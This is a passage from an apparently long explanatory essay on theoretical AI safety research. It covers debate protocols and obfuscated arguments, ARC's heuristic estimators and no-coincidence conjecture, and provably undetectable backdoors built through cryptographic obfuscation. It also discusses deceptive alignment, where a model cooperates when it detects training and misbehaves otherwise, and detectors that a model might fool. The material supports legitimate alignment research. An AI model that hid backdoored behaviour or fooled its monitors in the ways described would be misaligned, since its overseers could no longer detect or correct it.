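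"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses an exponential amount. The number of human judgements is constant, however long the argument is. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater's work and the judge's are limited.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also covers random judgements. One debater estimates the probability that a judgement comes out "yes". If the opponent disputes the estimate, the judge samples that judgement many times and compares the result with the estimate. This version assumes the argument is K-Lipschitz, meaning roughly that if the probability of every judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates the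 protocol with its constants. The judge draws 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. Using the natural logarithm, this is about 20 million samples of one judgement for K = 1. An argument that needs 1,000 nearly certain judgements all to hold has a K of about 1,000, so it requires about 20 trillion. These figures come from a proof and do not estimate what a real system would need, but they show how many more samples the protocol requires when an argument is sensitive.

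A larger obstacle is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach a conclusion through a short computation whose steps an AI can judge but a person cannot. The version that people can judge may be polynomially longer. If 1,000 steps become 1,000³, or a billion, the argument may be too long for the AI to write. The debaters can then expand only parts of it, as in the original recursive game, which makes obfuscation possible again.

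### Prover and estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to the recursive game but give the two debaters different jobs. The prover argues for an answer, and the estimator says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A round goes as follows:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to earlier ones.
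3. The prover picks a subclaim to examine next and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.

The last round ends with a claim that a person can judge directly. The prover gains when it correctly predicts the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities, and loses when it predicts the wrong one. An error shows up as a conflict between one round's probabilities and the next round's, or with the human judgement at the end. The stakes rise every round so that the gain from exposing an error late outweighs any earlier losses.

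An estimator facing the obfuscated 1,000-step argument can now assign each step a 99.9 percent probability of being true. The prover cannot identify the false step either, so it nearly always picks a true one. On a true step, the estimator's probability is off by only a thousandth, so the prover gains almost nothing and the estimator does not need to find the flaw.

The soundness half of the theorem generalises this. For any fixed prover, there is an estimator that needs comparable computation and gives probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. A prover that often answers the main question wrongly therefore receives less reward than one that answers honestly with a suitable argument.

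This half does not require the argument to be stable, but it has other limits. The estimator must have access to whatever the prover knows. In the comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving accepts that the result fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model. The estimator's size also grows by a factor of at least 2^(2q), which is about a million for ten subclaims, so a prover would have to spread 1,000 steps over several rounds. The proof builds the estimator by a procedure that, in the paper's words, "cannot be run", because every step needs the true answers. The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, but not that training would find it.

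### What stability requires

The other half of the theorem, completeness, guarantees that an honest prover earns a positive payoff against any estimator if two conditions hold. The first, provability, requires a single prover strategy to correctly answer the main question and every subclaim in the argument, for nearly all questions in the training distribution.

The other condition is stability. Suppose a claim has q subclaims whose correct answers are fixed. The estimator can assign any probabilities to the combinations of answers, as long as each individual subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, whatever probabilities it chooses, the main claim has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. When ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the main claim.

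If a majority of three subclaims decides the main claim, the main claim is wrong only if at least two subclaims are. In the worst case, the estimator assigns probability ε/2 to each of the three ways that exactly two can be wrong. Each subclaim then has probability ε of being wrong and the main claim has probability 1.5ε, so ρ is 1.5. If the main claim needs all q subclaims, the estimator can instead assign probability ε to each subclaim being the only one wrong. The main claim then has probability qε of being wrong, so ρ is q.

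For 1,000 steps that must all hold, this means the estimator can call the conclusion certainly false while being only 0.1 percent off on each step. The same probabilities defeated the obfuscated argument. The prover can't exploit them in either case, because the estimate for any step it picks is almost correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have the protocol reject both arguments, which they describe as erring on the side of safety.

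The effect on training depends on how ρ compounds. With d levels of subclaims, the proof guarantees an honest prover a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A prover that answers a fraction f of questions correctly can get at most f/ρ^(d+1), plus an error term that shrinks as the estimator grows. If each claim needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, three levels reach 1,000 steps, and the guaranteed reward is one ten-thousandth. If a majority of nine subclaims settles each claim, ρ is 1.8, three levels reach 729 steps, and the guaranteed reward is about a tenth. The theorem covers the first argument too, but the reward for honesty is too small to guide training.

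### An error in the first version

The June 2025 preprint contained a mistake in its main theorem. According to the July 2026 revision, the mistake was in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and they are now coauthors of the paper.

The original definition limited the conditional probability that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected definition limits only the marginal probability, the overall chance that each subclaim is wrong. In the majority of three example, if the estimator assumes that pairs fail together, the second subclaim has a 50 percent chance of being wrong when the first is wrong. The original definition excluded such patterns, although the game allows an estimator to use them.

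The correction also weakened what stability can guarantee. Brown-Cohen and Irving had illustrated stability with an argument in which 90 percent confidence in each subclaim should give, say, 95 percent confidence in the main claim. Under the corrected definition, an argument cannot guarantee this increase if errors in its subclaims could overturn the main claim. The estimator can assign its entire 10 percent of doubt to a combination of errors that overturns the main claim, which leaves confidence in that claim at 90 percent.

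For about a year, then, anyone who considered this counterexample resolved was relying on a faulty proof. A published theorem is stronger evidence once people who did not write it have worked through it. Software can also help. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, to formalise the main theorem on random judgements from their 2023 paper. Lean can detect an invalid inference, but people still have to judge whether the definitions capture what they meant.

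### How much of the problem is closed

In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 revision keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

She had always seen the difficulty as completeness. A judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated won't be fooled, but will also miss the honest arguments that look similar. In her view, the new protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. The honest proof that a primality test works needs all of its steps, so it is as unstable as the dishonest argument about factors. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), thought the result should significantly change the views of most people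 who knew of the problem. He also asked whether she considered the mere existence of a small estimator too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes is right that the family remains open in its original form. By the standard used for ELK strategies, the theorem answers the counterexample for stable arguments and excludes the rest by assumption. The protocol still achieves more than blanket distrust would, because it rewards honest provers that have stable arguments and limits the computation an estimator needs to resist dishonest ones.

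Its practical value depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting them by backing each human judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. But asking the judge more questions cannot establish that the pieces are independent. Ten studies that all use the same faulty data would count as ten votes for the same mistake. An unstable argument only makes the protocol less useful, because the protocol rejects it, but a majority vote over evidence wrongly thought to be independent can change the answer and so threatens safety too. Barnes also doubts that everything a model knows has a compact and stable argument behind it. She mentions unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without examples of correct translations, though she allows that such cases may be rare.

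The theorem is already part of a larger AISI plan. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. One condition is that the debate protocol has no obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues believed that the prover-estimator protocol, then unpublished, would satisfy it. According to AISI's summary of the paper, the plan also needs good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough of the model's possible behaviour. Anyone who completes this safety case will have to show that the arguments the model needs are stable, or accept that the model will lose debates in which it is right.

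Later work suggests that sensitivity is a feature of the problem, not just of one protocol. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater, partly because they doubt that two AIs will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. One of their methods works if the conclusion still holds when a fraction ε of the human answers change, and the number of spot checks it needs grows roughly as 1/ε. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this kind works for every computation. Intuitively, if the result depends on each of many unpredictable answers, the checker has to check them all. The proof covers only methods with one prover, so it does not rule out a better form of debate.

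*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) connects the two conditions through fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of functions with yes-or-no inputs. An argument's fractional block sensitivity equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable. If the argument meets Chen and colleagues' condition, this sensitivity is at most a constant times 1/ε. The paper then offers a new debate protocol based on it.

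Most of the progress therefore comes from making the assumption more precise. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano could say only that a trustworthy argument had to be small or "robust enough". Theorists can now calculate a number for a given argument structure, compare protocols by how they depend on that number, and find mistakes in each other's definitions. The proof also matters because it shows that a low number is enough for an honest prover to win without making the estimator's task intractable.

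Neither the proof nor the definition establishes how often the questions people care about have low sensitivity. Irving and Barnes both want to test this in experiments with human participants, using well-trained judges who engage deeply. Pfau proposes a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

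## Formal conjectures: what a proof or a refutation would show

Theorists could prove something about debate because they had defined the game, its players and its judge. Mechanistic anomaly detection still lacked a definition of "explanation", so ARC looked for a mathematical one. Filan introduced his 2023 interview with Mark Xu by describing this work as a possible way to define "mechanistic anomaly" mathematically.

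A formal proof is one kind of explanation, but it is too much to expect for most complicated systems. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, imagine 15 balls set moving at random on the left half of a frictionless pool table. If the balls move independently, it is easy to calculate that each is about equally likely to be on either half after 20 seconds. The same reasoning works for a gas. But it would give completely wrong answers about a physical system in which life evolved, so a proof that the estimate is accurate would have to show that life almost never evolves.

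### Arguments that stop short of proof

A heuristic argument gives a best estimate of a mathematical quantity without proving it. The standard example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², and there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N does.

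Multiplying the probabilities that x and x + 2 are prime relies on the presumption of independence, a default that holds until someone points out a connection. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Independence gives a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple of 3, but the true chance is 1/3, because x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

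Some corrections reverse the conclusion. The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but one number in each pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. It also predicts infinitely many solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, with about three for a and b up to a million, but there are none. Mathematicians found an identity that builds larger solutions from smaller ones and showed that every large solution must arise this way, so there cannot be any solutions without a small one.

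Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a formal system that could accept both the original argument and the corrections. Their model is the proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and decides whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression X and a set of arguments, and return a best guess at X in the light of those arguments. It would not have to find arguments itself. They asked for six properties:

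- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If somebody can prove that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An irrelevant argument does not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

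The conditions on irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" precisely enough. Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties.

One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best bounds that anyone has proved. Its estimates always stay within those bounds, but its estimates of the terms in a sum may not add up to its estimate of the sum. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. The best proved bounds on each are 0 and 1, so the candidate estimates each at 1/2, and these estimates add up to 2.

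Other candidates estimate how often a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and similar gates, outputs 1 on random inputs. An estimator that treats every gate's inputs as independent can miss correlations. For one small circuit it gives 30/64, although only 2 of the 8 possible inputs produce a 1. A more refined estimator accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns estimated probabilities below 0 or above 1, which violates the condition on proofs.

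Requiring every valid argument to improve the estimate would also be too strict. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore mislead even a good estimator.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, proposed a further principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They consider the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs it reaches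 the true value, 78. Before a proof arrives, the estimator should not expect it to move the estimate in either direction. Writing G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ for a part of that set, the condition is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator could satisfy this requirement trivially by recognising expressions of this form and returning the required answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also tried requiring its errors to average out over a given distribution of problems. For products of correlated bell-curve variables, they proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Approximate accuracy is achievable under some assumptions, but they left the general case open.

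Two years of work had clarified the requirements but had not produced an estimator that met them. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center turned to what it called a more concrete goal, outperforming random sampling.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

An estimator needs good arguments to produce good estimates, so ARC also needed a reason to believe that such arguments exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed an informal principle that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 percent, for example, mathematicians would look for an explanation. ARC applies the principle to AI. A trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network would, so something about its structure should explain the difference.

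Researchers disagreed about this intuition, which was hard to debate because it was so informal. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman proposed a version that is either true or false. It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates are all one-to-one, so the output always determines the input.

Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The property P(C) holds if C never turns an input that ends in n zeros into an output that ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that some polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, meets two conditions:

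1. Whenever P(C) holds, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
2. For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

Neyman suggests building the random circuits from n² layers of n gates each, with random wiring between layers. Each gate acts on three bits and is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on them.

To see why P(C) would be a remarkable coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random rearrangement of all the 3n-bit strings. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. Each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

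(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

With n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a hit, so the expected number of hits is 1,024 and the chance of none is about 1 in 10^445.

Real random circuits have the property more often than this, because some have a simple structure that guarantees it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, so P(C) holds. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that can be described in a short π.

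The number of circuits matters too, because even very unlikely things happen given enough opportunities, as Jacob Hilton of ARC points out in a comment. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1 percent chance of occurring, one should expect about ten to occur. For n = 20, Neyman's recipe gives at most about 10^70,000 circuits, each with a chance of about 10^(−455,000) of having the property by accident, so one should expect no accidental cases. Much larger circuits could have it by accident, but V's time limit grows with the circuit. Once circuits are large enough for accidents to be likely, V has enough time to test all 2^(2n) inputs.

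The second condition has to allow V some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The same calculation now gives a chance of about 1/e, or 37 percent, that P(C) holds. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, but the n unchanged bits may be the only evidence it can use. In that case, it will also accept similar circuits that lack the property. These mistakes are tolerable because random circuits rarely leave so many bits unchanged.

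### What a refutation would require

P(C) is false if even one input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros, and anyone can check such an input by running the circuit. Deciding whether P(C) holds is therefore a problem in coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems where every "no" answer has short evidence that is quick to check. NP is the corresponding class for "yes" answers. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it.

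If the two classes were the same, the conjecture would follow:

1. Since NP = coNP, the question of whether P(C) holds is also in NP.
2. By the definition of NP, there is a polynomial-time V that accepts some short π for every circuit with the property and never accepts a circuit without it.
3. V therefore meets the first condition. It accepts a random circuit only if P(C) holds, which happens much less than 1 percent of the time, so it meets the second condition as well.

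A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ. It would also prove that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, coNP would equal them both. Whether P equals NP is the most famous open problem in computer science, and no known method comes close to settling it, so an unconditional refutation is out of reach for now.

The derivation assumes that P(C) is rare among random circuits. Hilton considers this very likely and says that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if P(C) were not rare. If pairs of outputs are close enough to independent, a standard inequality limits the chance of no hits to about 2^(−n), which is below 0.1 percent for n = 10. This bound does not require circuits to behave exactly like random rearrangements.

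A conditional refutation, which assumes something unproved such as NP ≠ coNP, may be more feasible. But it would have to account for the advice π that V receives. If someone disguised a circuit so well that no efficient algorithm could tell that P(C) holds, π could still contain the original circuit and the random choices used to disguise it. V could then repeat the disguising and compare the result with C. A critic also can't refute the conjecture by presenting a circuit and proving that it has the property for no reason, since a short proof would itself serve as π. Eric Neyman notes in a comment that a non-constructive refutation would still be possible. It would show that every V misses some circuit, without identifying one.

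Without the tolerance for errors, V would have to reject every circuit that lacks the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists reject. To show this, one can build a reversible circuit from any ordinary circuit D. The new circuit acts on three blocks of bits, x, y and z. It changes nothing if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z all zeros keeps those zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has the property exactly when D never outputs 1. (The footnote in ARC's post that gives this construction states the last step backwards.) Deciding whether D ever outputs 1 is a standard hard problem, so a perfect V would provide short evidence for every question in coNP.

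### What a proof would leave open

The conjecture could be proved for reasons that have little to do with explanation. For example, a proof that NP = coNP would prove it by supplying evidence for P(C), but that evidence might not describe the circuit's structure in any recognisable way. ARC's earlier attempts had simpler flaws. Its first version for circuits concerned those that output 1 on every input. V could do well without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs, and the property was not surprising, because many natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute a constant. In a still simpler setting, counting triangles in random graphs, the principle turned out to be true for a fairly uninteresting reason.

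The reversible version avoids these problems, as far as ARC knows. Neyman nevertheless thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for "unsatisfying reasons" than false for such reasons. He also suspects that, if true, it is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because he doubts anyone could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. If he is right, there may never be a proof from those axioms. He hopes instead to find a specific V that seems to work, which people could trust as they trust a heuristic argument without a proof.

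Even a satisfying proof would establish only that a suitable π exists. It would not show how to find one, which a safety method requires. For a circuit of any size, finding π could be as hard as solving a difficult puzzle.

Neyman reports that ARC has experimented with small reversible circuits, and that those it generated in a way a commenter had suggested had very obvious structure that made P(C) hold. This is weak evidence about large circuits, because small ones are the easiest to understand. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones, given a plausible extra assumption. If that assumption holds, the conjecture is easier to attack, because refuting any of the stronger versions would also refute the original.

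### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson's *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) replaces random circuits with random neural networks. This only makes sense if a random network gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs. Otherwise, an output pattern that looks odd may be common among random networks.

They found that this depends on the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to a weighted sum of its inputs. Take two inputs to a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, and let k be the correlation between the sums they produce in one layer. The correlation in the next layer depends only on k and σ. If k is 0, the next correlation is

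(average of σ)² / (average of σ²),

where the averages are over a standard bell curve. So uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated only if σ averages zero. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that in this case, for nonlinear σ, every correlation other than 1 and −1 shrinks towards zero exponentially fast with depth. Otherwise it settles at some positive value.

The function tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero, meets the condition, but the widely used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, does not. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 as more layers are added. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output brings its average to zero and fixes the problem.

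This result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and it shows weaker independence than theorists have proved for reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson establish only that the remaining dependence between a network's outputs is polynomially small, whereas for circuits it is exponentially small. They say that a stronger result may require an exponentially wide network.

The conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, and depth proportional to log n. The supposed coincidence is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. The paper takes no position on whether the conjecture is true.

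As written, the network version of the conjecture seems to fail for a reason unrelated to explanation. If the outputs are nearly independent, each input has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an all-negative output. With 2^n inputs, the average number of all-negative outputs is one, and about 37 percent of random networks have none. V cannot accept all of those networks and also reject 99 percent of random networks. ARC's version avoids this problem because it has 2^(2n) relevant inputs and only n relevant output bits. Applying the network property to only half of the outputs would make it rare again.

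Dunbar and Aaronson suggest that if the no-coincidence conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models. But a refutation would show only that each V misses some circuits, not that training tends to produce them. ARC nonetheless says that a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction, unless the conjecture failed only because of its wording. Few informal alignment proposals include a comparable statement of what would count against them.

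### A defence that obfuscation defeats

The no-coincidence conjecture assumes that V receives a good π from somewhere. ARC's work on backdoors shows how hard it can be to extract the relevant information from a finished program. A backdoor is a change that makes a program behave differently on a secret trigger and normally almost everywhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which the defender can read the entire program:

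1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from an agreed class. Every function in the class answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

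If the attacker could choose the trigger, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

A defender with unlimited computing power wins with near certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. This dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. To win, the defender runs the suspect program on a sample of random inputs, learns a new function from the answers, and checks whether the new function agrees with the program on the input in question. A small sample probably misses the points that the attacker changed, so the new function tends to give the original answer. The defender repeats the process with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

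This general strategy can take exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, there is also an efficient defence. Sometimes defence is easier than learning. Decision trees, which reach an answer by checking one input bit after another, have a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the bits the tree checked before answering, and flag the input if there were too many.

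Suppose, for example, that ε is 2^(−60) and the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints. If f checks a bits on the trigger and f* checks b bits, the two trees disagree on every input that shares those bits with the trigger, which is at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. So a + b must be at least 60, and one of the trees must check at least 30 bits. A random input follows a path that long in the original tree less than about once in a million times, so a long path is a strong sign of a backdoor.

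Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call a defence of this kind mechanistic, because it uses information about how the program reached its answer. They have few examples. Thomas Read found an obstacle to such defences for formulas made of logic gates. In his example, a single input triggers a formula's backdoor, but every combination of inputs to each gate occurs at least one time in eight, so a defender who looks for unusual activity at individual gates would find nothing.

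For polynomial-size circuits in general, they prove that no efficient defence exists if two cryptographic assumptions hold. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The other is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, so that the scrambled versions of two equal-sized programs with the same behaviour look alike to any efficient observer. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and scrambles its code. The proof then changes the program in two steps:

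1. Replace the key with a "punctured" key that works everywhere except at the trigger, and write the correct answer for the trigger into the program. The behaviour is unchanged, so the scrambled program looks the same to the defender.
2. Flip the written answer. The punctured key gives no usable information about the correct answer at the trigger, so the defender cannot tell that it is now wrong.

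The result is a working backdoor, and an efficient defender can do almost no better than guess. A defence that is possible in principle can therefore be infeasible in practice, even when the defender can see the whole program. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with few layers, which are less powerful.

### Watching the program take shape

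ARC uses backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI cooperates when it detects signs of training and misbehaves otherwise. The analogy is imperfect because in deceptive alignment no attacker has to make the misbehaviour work for a random trigger. This weakens the defences based on learning. If training produced a deceptive model, learning a new model from its behaviour may reproduce the problem. A mechanistic defence might do better, since it could look for the part of the network that checks whether training is still going on.

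The negative result is also limited, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce the exact construction in the proof. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues consider it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers already find them hard to reverse-engineer.

They suggest a possible solution. In their construction, a defender who knew the original, unpunctured key could easily find the trigger. The finished program hides the key, but a record of how the attacker built the program would contain it. AI developers have a similar advantage because they can observe all of training, including the data. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training creates it, as described earlier, and use that record as advice.

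Mike Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), goes further. He believes that monitoring training is necessary for probes that an adversarial model cannot fool. He also sees a link, which ARC does not fully understand, between watching a network form and finding a short description of a process that could have produced it. His example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed specifies the network, but running it means repeating the training. Winer guesses that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

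Nobody has shown that using the training record gets around the obfuscation result. Knowing the key helps because cryptographers understand exactly what it does, whereas a training record is a vast number of small weight changes, each of which may be as hard to interpret as the finished network. Winer describes many of ARC's ideas here as half-baked. He thinks good toy examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

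## A numerical standard: matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center now compares its estimation methods with random sampling, which means running a network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the outputs. It adopted this benchmark in *Competing with sampling*, where it admitted that its earlier work on estimation had lacked one. Sampling works on any network, requires no understanding of it, and has an error that is easy to calculate.

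ARC wants better estimates for a form of adversarial training. A model M receives inputs from a distribution D, and a detector C marks each output as catastrophic (1) or harmless (0). Developers adjust D to make catastrophes more frequent and adjust M to make them less frequent. For both they need to know how often C outputs 1. If catastrophes are rare, a sample will probably contain none and give the developers nothing to work with. (The scheme also needs a detector that M cannot fool, which ARC hopes to get from mechanistic anomaly detection.)

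Suppose C outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Suppose also that the structure of M, C and D shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18), and sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability from about a million samples and multiply the results. That takes about 3 million samples, or fewer if the conditions have structure that can be used instead of sampling.

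A person can follow this example, but ARC expects the structure of real networks to be too complicated for people to understand fully. It therefore wants to write explanations in a formal language for an algorithm to read. Most research on interpreting neural networks aims instead at a partial understanding that people can share.

### The principle in symbols and in words

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M_θ be a network with architecture M and weights θ, and let x be a random input. In ARC's first version, for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

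1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The same estimator has to work for every setting of an architecture's weights. The explanation can depend on the weights, but the same explanation has to work at every level of accuracy.

The first condition limits the running time to a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times. The second limits the squared error to the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take. If the network outputs 1 for half its inputs and 0 for the rest, the variance is 1/4 and the estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average.

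ARC's case for this standard relies on the no-coincidence principle. A circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49 percent of inputs, but a simple heuristic argument predicts 50 percent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A gap of this size could not arise by chance over so many inputs, so ARC reasons that something in the circuit must cause it. Several gates might reuse the same input, and π can then specify the resulting correlation. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 settings. In that case π only has to identify those ten bits, because the estimator can check the settings itself.

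The second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If there is time for just 512 runs, the estimator can check half the settings and assume an average of 1/2 for the others. If the outputs are as irregular as coin flips, its expected squared error is about 1/8,192, compared with about 1/2,048 for sampling. No explanation could reduce the estimator's error by much, because the outputs have no further structure.

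An estimator that only matches sampling would not help with rare catastrophes. If the true probability is 10^(−18), an estimator that always returns zero satisfies the error bound for any budget up to about 10^18 runs, since sampling would probably return zero too. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to use. This is unproven, so the principle could be true and still be of little use for safety.

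### Estimating without generalising from samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimator "mechanistic" if, roughly, it deduces its answer from the network's structure. Mike Winer of ARC gives a rule, which he considers incomplete, that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of a network. If two neurons are active together on 100 sampled inputs, for instance, a mechanistic estimator may not treat them as correlated in general on that basis. Winer hopes this will help with deceptive models, whose behaviour on tested inputs may be a poor guide to their behaviour on others.

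He illustrates the rule with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2^30, about a billion, gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 6 = 2 × 3 gets +1, and 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 gets −1. The task is to estimate the average score.

Suppose somebody checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 530 scores of +1 and 470 of −1, a total of 60. Sampling gives an estimate of 60/1,000 = 0.06 for the average score, assuming that the other numbers resemble the ones checked. A mechanistic estimator can instead start from an estimate of zero, presuming that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The checks then change its estimates only for those 1,000 numbers, so its new estimate of the average over all 2^30 numbers is 60/2^30, or about 0.00000006.

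If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, whereas an average of 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate is then about a thousand times closer. Winer grants that it could also perform terribly, because it assumes that the scores balance out and that they are uncorrelated, and mathematicians have proved only the first. ARC claims that if the scores were correlated, there would be an argument explaining why, and the estimator could use that argument as advice.

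### Stopping the explanation from giving the answer

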